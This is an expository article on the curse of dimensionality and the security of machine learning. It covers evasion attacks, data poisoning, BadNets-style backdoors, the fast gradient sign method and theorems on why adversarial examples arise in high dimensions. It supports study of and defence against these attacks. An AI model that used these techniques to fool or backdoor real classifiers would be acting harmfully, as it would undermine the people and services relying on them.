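# The curse of dimensionality and the security of machine learning systems

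## What the curse of dimensionality is, and which attacks it bears on

The curse of dimensionality is a name for the difficulties that arise when a problem has many variables, chiefly because the number of cases to examine grows exponentially with the number of variables. The American mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase in the 1950s. Statisticians and computer scientists have since applied it well beyond his original use, including in arguments about the security of machine learning. A model that sorts images or answers questions takes inputs with thousands of coordinates and computes with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers. According to several theories, this scale helps an attacker make the model fail, because tiny changes add up across coordinates and no test can cover more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. In other results, high dimension hinders the attacker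 or helps the defender.

Bellman met the problem in dynamic programming, his method for planning a sequence of decisions. The preface to his 1957 book, excerpted in MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books*, describes a system whose state is a vector of quantities, such as positions and momenta, or stockpiles and production capacities. A decision is a choice of how to transform that vector. In the preface to a 1956 report, Bellman wrote of the obstacles that come with many variables: "All this may be subsumed under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'" (quoted in Ellis, 2024, *The Curse of Dimensionality*).

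*High-Dimensional Data Analysis* (Donoho, 2000) recounts how Bellman illustrated the curse with a grid. With a spacing of 1/10 along each axis, a cube in 10 dimensions has 10^10 grid points and a cube in 20 dimensions has 10^20. Bellman concluded that nobody would ever optimise a function of a few dozen variables by trying every point. He offered dynamic programming as the alternative, since it replaces one large search with a succession of smaller ones. This only partly avoids the problem, because the method still needs the value of the best plan from every possible state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

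The same arithmetic applies to learning from data. Suppose we know only that a function of d variables cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Donoho gives the standard result that no method of estimating the function from n noisy examples can guarantee a mean squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−2/(2+d)). If the constant in that bound is 1, a typical error of 0.1 takes 10^(d+2) examples, or a trillion when d is 10. The bound describes the worst case among all functions that meet the condition. Image classifiers learn from far fewer examples with far larger d, so the functions they learn must have a good deal of structure that the bound does not assume.

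### Three different counts

Writers on machine learning use the word "dimension" for three separate counts, and a theorem about one seldom carries over to another.

The input dimension, d, is the number of coordinates in an input. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has red, green and blue values at each pixel, so d is 3,072. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger images, d is 150,528.

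The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. In one of Donoho's examples, a family of curves all rise at the same slope and drop by 1 at a single moment, and each curve is recorded at 32 points. Each record has 32 coordinates, but the time of the drop determines all of them, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The codimension is the input dimension, d, minus the intrinsic dimension, and it counts the directions that lead away from the data. Here it is 31. Recording the same curves at 1,000 points would raise d to 1,000 and leave the intrinsic dimension at 1. Enlarging a photograph has much the same effect. Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of real images in several ways, and the estimates usually fall far below d.

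The number of parameters, p, is a property of the model and depends only partly on the data. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A linear classifier that sorts 3,072-coordinate images into ten classes has 30,730 of them. Adding a layer of 10,000 intermediate units between input and output raises p roughly a thousandfold, to about 30.8 million, without changing d.

### Volume, distance and angle when d is large

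If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image is a point in the unit cube with d dimensions. Dividing each axis into 10 equal parts gives 10^d cells, which is 1,000 in three dimensions and 10^3,072 for the small colour image. A test set of a trillion images could reach at most one in every 10^3,060 of those cells. Without further knowledge of the model, a test that finds no errors gives no assurance about the other cells. The count overstates the problem for ordinary use, because nearly all of the cells contain something like television static, which no camera produces. If natural images vary in only k directions, the relevant count is closer to 10^k. An attacker, however, can also submit images that no camera could have taken.

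In high dimensions, random points are also almost equally far from one another, in relative terms. The squared distance between two points is a sum of d squared differences, one for each coordinate. For two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the squared difference has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. Two random points in the d-dimensional unit cube therefore have an expected squared distance of d/6, with a standard deviation of √(7d/180). At d = 3,072 those figures are 512 and about 10.9, so the points are about 22.6 apart, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24. In the unit square, two random points are about 0.52 apart, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The typical distance is thus more than forty times larger at d = 3,072, while the standard deviation is almost the same.

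This is a simple result related to concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set of non-negligible size. Donoho lists concentration among the "blessings of dimensionality" because quantities that average over many coordinates become very predictable. The calculation above assumes that the coordinates are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and distances between photographs vary much more than distances between random points.

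Angles show a similar regularity, in that two random vectors in high dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, their inner product is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the inner product is typically about 1/√d in size. At d = 3,072 that is 0.018, which puts the angle within about one degree of perpendicular. The chance that the inner product exceeds 0.1 is below one in two million.

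### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker who may change an input without limit can simply replace it, so most of the theory sets a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring size. For a change v with coordinates v₁ to v_d:

- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |v₁| + … + |v_d|;
- the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(v₁² + … + v_d²);
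- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate.

If none of the d coordinates changes by more than ε, the squared changes add up to at most dε², so the Euclidean length of the change is at most ε√d. It reaches that maximum when every coordinate changes by the full ε. Experiments on images often use an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. With 3,072 coordinates, this limit allows a Euclidean length of up to about 1.74.

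| Change to a 3,072-coordinate image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in every coordinate | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One coordinate from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean length 0.5, spread evenly | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 |

A faint change to every coordinate thus has a greater Euclidean length than the largest possible change to a single coordinate. The factor of √d grows with image size, so at 224 by 224 pixels the same 8/255 allows a length of about 12.2, seven times as much. Anyone who claims that vulnerability grows with d therefore has to say which norm stays fixed as d rises.

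Suppose that one particular direction in the input space leads to an error. A random change of length 1.74 is nearly perpendicular to that direction, so it moves the image only about 0.03 along it. An attacker who knows the direction and is limited to the same Euclidean length can move the image the full 1.74 along it, which is √d, or about 55, times as far. A model can therefore tolerate random noise well and still fail under a much smaller deliberate change.

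### The attacks and the attackers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the usual names for the attacks, which come from the research literature. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes what the model learns by corrupting part of the training data or the updates computed from them. Some poisoning attacks degrade the model on all inputs. For instance, early attackers of spam filters sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate email, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. Other poisoning attacks target a few chosen inputs and leave the model's behavior on the rest unchanged.

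A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker. The BadNets attack of 2017 added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in backdoor poisoning the attacker must control both the training data and the later input.

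The relevant dimension depends on the attack. Evasion is a search through the space of inputs, so d and the intrinsic dimension matter. Poisoning acts on the parameters, so p matters. When many participants jointly train a model by sending updates to a server, each update is a vector with p coordinates, and a hostile update can differ from the others in any of them. Backdoors involve both d and p, because the trigger is a pattern in the input and the response to it is stored in the parameters.

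Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and its gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and grey-box attackers fall somewhere between. Analysts study the white-box case because it is the worst one for the defender. Most outsiders are closer to the black-box case, but recent techniques for it typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that with full knowledge, and reuse the result on the target.

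Adversarial training has held up comparatively well among defences against evasion. At each stage of training, the defender generates adversarial examples against the current model and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. This takes a lot of computation, because the defender must generate new examples as the model changes, and it usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest known attacks within the budget. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that bypassed 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 published defences, both using stronger attacks than the defenders had tried. Because stronger attacks may still be found, measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure.

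Restricting attacks to small changes within a norm also simplifies what real attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues recount a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation, and mathematical results about ε-sized changes do not cover such methods.

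### When an altered input counts as an adversarial example

"The model gets it wrong" sounds clear enough, but researchers have formalised it in ways that can give very different answers. Write h(x) for the model's answer on an input x, c(x) for the true answer, and x′ for an altered input within distance ε of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the main definitions by what each compares with h(x′):

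- changed prediction: h(x′) ≠ h(x);
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x);
- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Under any of these definitions, the adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has an adversarial example x′ within distance ε. The robustness is the average distance from x to the nearest adversarial example. The definitions agree if the model is right about x and the true answer stays the same throughout the ε-neighbourhood. Imperceptible changes to a photograph plausibly leave the true answer the same, so experimenters can score an attacked image against its original label.

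In other cases, the definitions give different results. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, distance is the number of flipped bits, and the true answer is "yes" exactly when seven particular bits are all 1. A model that has learned this rule perfectly has no errors for an attacker to reach, so its error-region risk is zero and its error-region robustness is infinite. Yet an attacker can change its prediction by flipping 3.5 bits on average. Under the changed-prediction definition, the model therefore looks fragile, even though every changed prediction is correct.

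The choice of definition can also make a bad model look robust. Suppose the model requires those seven bits and 20 irrelevant ones to be 1. On uniformly random inputs it almost always answers "no", which is right 99.2% of the time. Changing its prediction takes 13.5 flips on average, by a formula that Diochnos and colleagues prove, and the corrupted-instance definition gives about 13.4. But to reach an input that the model gets wrong, the attacker usually needs only to set the seven relevant bits to 1, which takes 3.5 flips on average. Diochnos and colleagues show that FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces overlong rules of this kind for many targets. They argue for the error-region definition as the default because it alone guarantees that the model gets the altered input wrong. However, this definition is hard to apply in practice because it requires the true answer for every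 altered input, and nobody has a formula for that when the inputs are photographs.

All of these definitions depend on whether a suitable x′ exists, though finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation. They also assume an attacker who has complete knowledge of the model, the true answers and the distribution of inputs. A theorem that adversarial examples exist near most inputs therefore doesn't show whether an attacker with a limited number of queries would find one.

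## How many small changes add up: the linear argument and input gradients

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, and that a linear function of many variables can change a lot when each variable changes slightly. The researchers who first reported adversarial examples in deep neural networks, in 2013, had suspected nearly the opposite, that the networks were too irregular, with small pockets of error scattered among the correct answers. The linear argument also gives a quick way to find adversarial examples.

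### A linear score

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. With two classes, the sign of the score determines the predicted class. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each coordinate then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the score rises by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. If a typical weight has size m, the increase is about εmd, which grows in proportion to d even though no coordinate changes by more than ε.

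If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, most of the contributions cancel and the sum is typically about εm√d. With 3,072 coordinates, ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.01, the attacker moves the score by about 0.96, while random signs typically move it by about 0.017.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. They trained it to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Changes of this size to the pixels are large and visible, though people can still read the digits.

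### Whether the score grows as well

The attacker's εmd matters only relative to the score the attacker has to overturn. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that if weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as d rises, w·x also grows in proportion to d, so the ratio of εmd to w·x stays constant. They found that enlarging MNIST digits did not make a linear classifier any easier to fool. They also built a linear problem with 10,000 coordinates and no adversarial examples. In each image, the left half is noise and the right half is all black or all white. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey to reach the boundary, a change anyone would notice.

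Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, made the same objection, calling the required score a "moving target", and concluded that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples. That conclusion is too strong, because a linear model can still be fragile at any particular d if its margin is small. The objection removes one reason to expect vulnerability to grow with d.

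Two artificial data sets show when dimension matters. In both, the label y is +1 or −1, and each of the d coordinates equals y·a plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The classifier predicts the sign of the sum of the coordinates. The signal contributes y·a·d to this sum, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.3√d, and the attacker can shift the sum by up to εd toward the wrong sign. The robust accuracy is therefore Φ((a − ε)√d / 0.3), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

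In the first data set, a is 0.09 at every d, so each new coordinate brings as much evidence as the last. In the second, the Euclidean distance from the centre of each class to the boundary, a√d, stays at 0.9, so the signal in each coordinate gets weaker as d rises. The two coincide at d = 100. Without an attack, the classifier is right at least 99.8% of the time in every case. With ε = 8/255, the robust accuracies are:

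| d | Fixed signal per coordinate | Fixed Euclidean margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 784 | above 99.99% | 52.9% |
| 3,072 | above 99.99% | 0.3% |

In the first data set, higher dimension helps the defender because the noise averages out and the signal in each coordinate, a, exceeds ε. If a were below ε, the same averaging would help the attacker. In the second data set, the attacker's Euclidean reach, ε√d, exceeds the margin of 0.9 once d passes about 820. The result also depends on the norm. If the attacker's budget were a fixed Euclidean length, the second data set would be equally robust at every d.

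The objection also assumes that the weights line up with the input, so that the terms of w·x mostly add. If the weights are unrelated to the input, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so w·x grows only like m√d while the attacker's total still grows like md. This is roughly the case for neural networks at the start of training, because their initial weights are random.

### From a linear score to the gradient of the loss

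Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For small changes to an input, the loss is approximately linear, and its gradient with respect to the input takes the place of w. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε therefore changes each coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. A white-box attacker needs to compute only one gradient, which takes about as much computation as a training step.

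At ε = 0.25, the method made a nonlinear network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits. At ε = 0.1, it made another misclassify 87.15% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes. Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that the networks were nearly linear. They noted that designers choose components that behave linearly because such components are easier to train. One example is the ReLU, which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

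*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) corrected the predicted rate of growth by accounting for the fact that typical weights shrink as d rises. Standard practice draws each initial weight with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, so that signals neither die out nor explode from layer to layer. For a unit that reads the whole input, the weights are then about 1/√d in size, and the attacker's total grows like ε·d/√d = ε√d.

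Their proof extends this to many layers by counting paths. The derivative of an output with respect to one input coordinate is a sum over all the paths through the network from that coordinate to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and zero otherwise. The weights are random with mean zero, so when we square this sum and average, the products of different paths vanish, leaving only the squares of single paths. At each step of a path, the squared weight averages 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and the ReLU is on half the time, so the step contributes a factor of one over the number of inputs. In a fully connected network, where every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, the number of paths is the product of the widths of the hidden layers. These widths cancel with the factors from the steps, so the average squared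 derivative is 1/d.

Each coordinate of the gradient is thus about 1/√d in size, so the gradient's ℓ2 norm does not depend on d and its ℓ1 norm grows like √d. Neither norm depends on the depth or width of the network. The result also covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, provided that all input coordinates have the same pattern of paths to the output. It assumes that the ReLUs switch on and off independently of the weights, which is an approximation, and it does not cover networks with shortcuts that skip layers. Layers that average neighbouring units reduce the gradient. In the experiments, networks with such layers were more robust than otherwise similar ones, but less robust than the theory predicted.

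### Gradients after training

The proof no longer applies once training changes the weights. To see whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained a convolutional network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength, all with the same number of parameters. They then attacked held-out images with repeated gradient steps, within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08% of the pixel range.

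Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. The average ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew linearly with √d, which increases eightfold from the smallest images to the largest, and vulnerability grew with it. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on d and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy on unaltered images had begun to fall. Copied pixels add no information, so a network could have averaged them and been as robust as on the small images, but ordinary training did not produce such a network. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier probably avoided the problem because its weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, and so aligned with the signal.

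Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the test in the other direction, shrinking about 80,000 photographs in 12 classes from their original 256 by 256 pixels. The dependence on d was essentially the same. With adversarial training, however, the networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the extra detail helped the defender.

Another experiment kept CIFAR-10 at its original size and varied the training method. The average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost exactly, whichever method was used. This supports the linear approximation for very small changes. Changes in that experiment were limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, while the common limit of 8/255 is about 3.1%, and the gradient at the starting point is a less reliable guide to changes that large.

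Gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, and the gap grew like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training examples, a network may tend to keep the gradients it had at the start of training. If so, theorems about networks with random weights may describe part of a trained network's behaviour.

### Theorems about random networks

A large gradient does not guarantee a changed answer, because the gradient might shrink or turn before the output changes sign. A series of theorems rules this out for networks with random weights. In the linear case, suppose the input has length √d and the random weight vector has length 1. The two are nearly perpendicular, so the score is typically about 1 in size, and a step of length about 1 along the weight vector can reverse its sign. That step is 1/√d of the input's length, or 1.8% when d is 3,072. A much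 shorter step would usually fail, so an attacker can do essentially no better than this scale when the weights are random.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x, following the gradient for a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 as d grows. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which another classifier would be robust, so the weakness here comes from the network, not the data.

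Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step suffices when there is a single hidden layer, even if that layer is much wider than the input. For an input of length √d, their proof rests on three facts:

- the output is at most about 1 in size;
- the gradient's length is also about 1, whatever d is;
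- the gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √d.

The network is almost linear over the short distance the attacker needs, though it may be very complicated across distances comparable to √d. Bubeck and colleagues checked this on random networks, using 100 inputs for each of 100 sets of weights. Once the input dimension and the width both exceeded 50, a single step changed the output's sign every time, and the step needed stayed about the same size as either number grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but they needed larger dimensions and widths before the sign changed for every input.

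The proof for ReLU networks required the width to stay below roughly exp(d^0.24), which left open whether enormously wide networks might be safer. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) removed this limit and showed that such networks are not safer. Their result also covers many kinds of unit besides the ReLU. They proved that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the direction in which the attacker moves the input, rather than in every direction around the input.

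*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the ‖x‖/√d result to any fixed number of layers, with a constant that grows exponentially with that number. It also shows that if depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute almost the same output for every input. An attacker then can't change the predicted class, but the network is useless as a classifier.

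Results for convolutional networks came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth, but at a distance greater than ‖x‖/√d, and it gave no method for finding them. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed that a single gradient step finds an adversarial example at a distance on the order of ‖x‖/√d with probability at least 0.95. Their proof requires smooth activation functions, so it covers smoothed versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself.

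All of these theorems use the changed-prediction definition of an adversarial example. An untrained network has not learned any task, so its answers were not right to begin with.

### From random to trained networks

Trained networks have adversarial examples at a similar scale. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, after scaling every image to length 28 so that ‖x‖/√d equals 1. They found an adversarial example within a few units of most of the 1,000 test images they tried. This agrees with the theorem about random networks but does not establish that the cause is the same.

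Evidence on whether trained networks are nearly linear is mixed. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a vast number of regions, and its gradient can change at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the fast gradient sign method moves images across many of these regions, more than a random direction does, and concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does rule out the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear around each input. But the proofs for random networks only require the total change in the gradient to be small, and it can be small even if the gradient changes slightly at many borders.

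Adversarial training is a clearer exception. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one type of network's error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Bubeck and colleagues recount that later researchers found these networks still fail when the attacker takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. For these networks, the initial gradient is no longer enough to find the nearest error.

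Some theorems do cover training. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) studied very wide networks with one hidden layer, whose weights can fit the data while barely moving from their random starting values. This is called lazy training, and theorists can prove that it produces accurate classifiers. Wang and colleagues proved that a single gradient step on the input, of length about ‖x‖/√d, still changes the network's answer, whichever training algorithm chose the weights. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, robust accuracy dropped sharply at about that perturbation size, and it was higher when they let the weights move further from the start.

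The proof requires a width between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants that Wang and colleagues leave unspecified. If those constants were 1, no width would meet both conditions until d reached about 3 million. The theorem therefore describes behavior as d grows very large and may not apply to an image with 3,072 coordinates. The experiments are better evidence for images of that size.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied trained networks without assuming random weights. Their networks have one hidden layer of any width, and their data are n training examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They first constructed a network that classifies every example correctly and resists any change shorter than a fixed fraction of √d. Each of its hidden units responds to a single example, which keeps the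 gradient small. They then proved that gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, if it fits the data, converges to a network that can be fooled by a change of length about √(d/n). This change is the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, rescaled to that length. Subtracting it from any positive example, or adding it to any negative one, reverses the network's answer.

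When n is comparable to d and the examples are almost exactly perpendicular, that length is a constant, as in the random case. Because the vector depends only on the data, it works on every network of this kind that training might produce, and an attacker who knows the training set would not need to see the model.

The theorem requires n to be at most about d/3. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 coordinates each, so it is far outside that range. Vardi and colleagues partly relax the limit by counting only the examples closest to the decision boundary, as measured by the network's output. In their experiments, the same vector also changed the network's answer on almost every example when n was much larger than d.

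## Concentration of measure and the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable

The theorems about random and lazily trained networks attribute adversarial examples to the network. Another group of theorems, most of them from 2018, starts from the data and applies concentration of measure to a model's errors. If the errors fill a non-negligible part of a suitable high-dimensional space, almost every input is close to an error, regardless of the model's architecture or training. Some researchers inferred that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples on certain kinds of data.

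### Concentration and isoperimetry

Take a space of inputs with a probability distribution μ and a measure of distance. To expand a set E by b is to add every point within distance b of it, which gives a larger set E_b. The concentration function is

α(b) = 1 − inf{μ(E_b) : μ(E) ≥ 1/2}.

In words, α(b) is the largest share of the probability that can remain outside a set after the set is expanded by a distance b, if it originally held at least half of the probability. A space is concentrated when α(b) is close to zero at distances b much shorter than the typical distance between two points.

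Finding α(b) means finding the set that expands most slowly, which is an isoperimetric problem. In the classical example, the shape that encloses a given area with the shortest perimeter is a circle. On a sphere, the set that expands most slowly is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. When a set expands by a tiny distance, it gains roughly the size of its boundary times that distance. A cap gains the least because it has the smallest boundary of any set of its size, and since an expanded cap is still a cap, the same is true at every later step. The worst case for an attacker is therefore a model whose errors form a single cap, and a defender who could choose where the errors lie would put them there to keep them as far as possible from everything else.

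In high dimensions, even a cap is close to most points on the sphere. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.045 when d is 500. About 95% of the sphere's surface lies within 0.09 of the equator. A cap centred on the north pole that covers 0.1% of the surface starts 3.09 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 3.09/√500, or about 0.14. A typical point therefore has to move only about 0.14 to reach the cap, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Splitting the same errors among ten smaller caps in perpendicular directions would reduce the typical distance to about 0.10.

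*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives explicit bounds for the unit sphere and the unit cube. Φ has the same meaning as in the previous section.

| Space | Share of points farther than b from a set that holds at least half |
|---|---|
| Unit sphere in d dimensions, distance along the surface | at most √(π/8) · exp(−(d−1)b²/2) |
| Gaussian, each coordinate with variance 1 | at most 1 − Φ(b) |
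| Unit cube, uniform distribution | at most 1 − Φ(b√(2π)) |

The slowest-expanding sets for the Gaussian are half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary, so a set with Gaussian probability Φ(a) has probability at least Φ(a + b) after it is expanded by a distance b. The bound for the cube follows because replacing each coordinate z of a Gaussian vector with Φ(z) gives a uniform point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Expanding a set in the cube by some distance therefore gives it at least as much probability as expanding the corresponding Gaussian set by about 2.5 times that distance. The law of robustness, a later theorem about how many parameters a robust model needs, also assumes isoperimetry.

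### The premises of the argument

The argument for inevitability rests on three premises:

1. The inputs spread smoothly over a concentrated space, and no tiny region holds most of the probability.
2. The model's errors, or the inputs that it assigns to other classes, occupy a non-negligible part of that space.
3. The chosen distance tracks what people fail to notice, so a short move leaves an image looking the same.

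If inputs are spread smoothly and the target is not negligibly small, most inputs lie a short distance from the target. Moving an input that distance produces an adversarial example, rather than a visible change in what the input shows, only if short distances correspond to changes people barely notice.

The theorems assume that photographs spread in this way, which is an empirical question. The assumption that the target is large is easier to accept, since any model with a measurable test error has a non-negligible set of errors. Unlike a theorem about errors, a theorem about other classes applies even to a perfect classifier, but that classifier's changed answers may be correct. The argument therefore depends on the premise about perception, which none of the theorems proves.

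### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the argument on artificial data that meet its assumptions about spread. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model must identify which sphere it came from. Moving a point along its sphere never changes the true answer, so any point on that sphere that the model misclassifies is an error under the error-region definition.

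"Adversarial Spheres" uses the cap argument to prove that if a model's accuracy on the inner sphere is q, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(q)/√d. For an error rate of 0.1% and d = 500, this limit is the 0.14 calculated above. The limit rises very slowly as the model improves. To double it to 0.28, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 10 billion.

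Gilmer and colleagues then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points at d = 500. It made no mistakes on 20 million new random points. But by taking gradient steps along the inner sphere, they found errors an average of 0.18 from their starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network's true error rate is unknown, but for a rate of 1 in 10 million the limit would be 0.23. At d = 100 the average distance to an error was about 0.7, and the attack found no errors at the dimensions they tried from 10 to 90.

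To compare networks more closely with the limit, they trained 60 of them in three designs, the largest with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. The training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At several stages of training, the researchers estimated each network's error rate from a million random points and its average distance to an error by attacking 100 points. The measured distances were always close to the theoretical maximum for the error rate. A few were slightly above it, partly because the attack does not always find the nearest error. On these data, then, only a lower error rate could have made the networks much more robust.

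One of the designs also showed that zero error is attainable. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it classifies both spheres perfectly if each of 500 coefficients lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited data, training found such an ellipsoid, and no adversarial examples remained. With a million training points, the network again made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but well over half of its coefficients were outside the range. A random point has a small value in every coordinate, so the network's output depends almost entirely on the average of the coefficients, and the errors in individual coefficients cancel out. An attacker can cause a mistake by moving a point toward an axis whose coefficient is wrong.

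The same limit does not apply to handwritten digits, where a 1% error rate does not force errors to be close. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set that contains 1% of MNIST images and is as far as possible from the rest. The set they found lies at the extreme end of the direction in which the digits vary most, at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. An adversarially trained network had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but its errors were at an estimated distance of 5.0. Ordinary networks are therefore much more fragile on MNIST than they need to be at their error rates.

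### Error regions in any concentrated space

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a version that does not require knowing which sets expand most slowly. It applies to every model on every concentrated space and uses the error-region definition. If a model has error rate δ, and b₁ is a distance for which α(b₁) is less than δ, then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.

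The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the inputs farther than b₁ from every error hold at least half of the probability. Expanding that set by b₁ covers at least 1 − α(b₁) of the space. The remainder has probability below δ, which is too small to contain all the errors, so at least one error lies within b₁ of an input in the set. This contradicts the definition of the set, so the inputs within b₁ of an error must hold more than half of the probability. Expanding this second set by b₂ then covers all but α(b₂) of the space.

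On the sphere with d = 500 and an error rate of 0.1%, this method gives a distance of 0.16 for half of all points and 0.29 for 99% of them. The direct calculation with caps gives 0.14 and 0.24. Mahloujifar and colleagues thus accept somewhat looser constants in exchange for generality. They apply the theorem to normal Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces that satisfy α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂b²d) for fixed constants k₁ and k₂. In such a space, any budget above

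(√ln(k₁/δ) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂d)

brings all but a share γ of the inputs within reach of an error. The error rate enters only through the square root of a logarithm. A defender would need an error rate that falls exponentially with d to keep this budget from shrinking.

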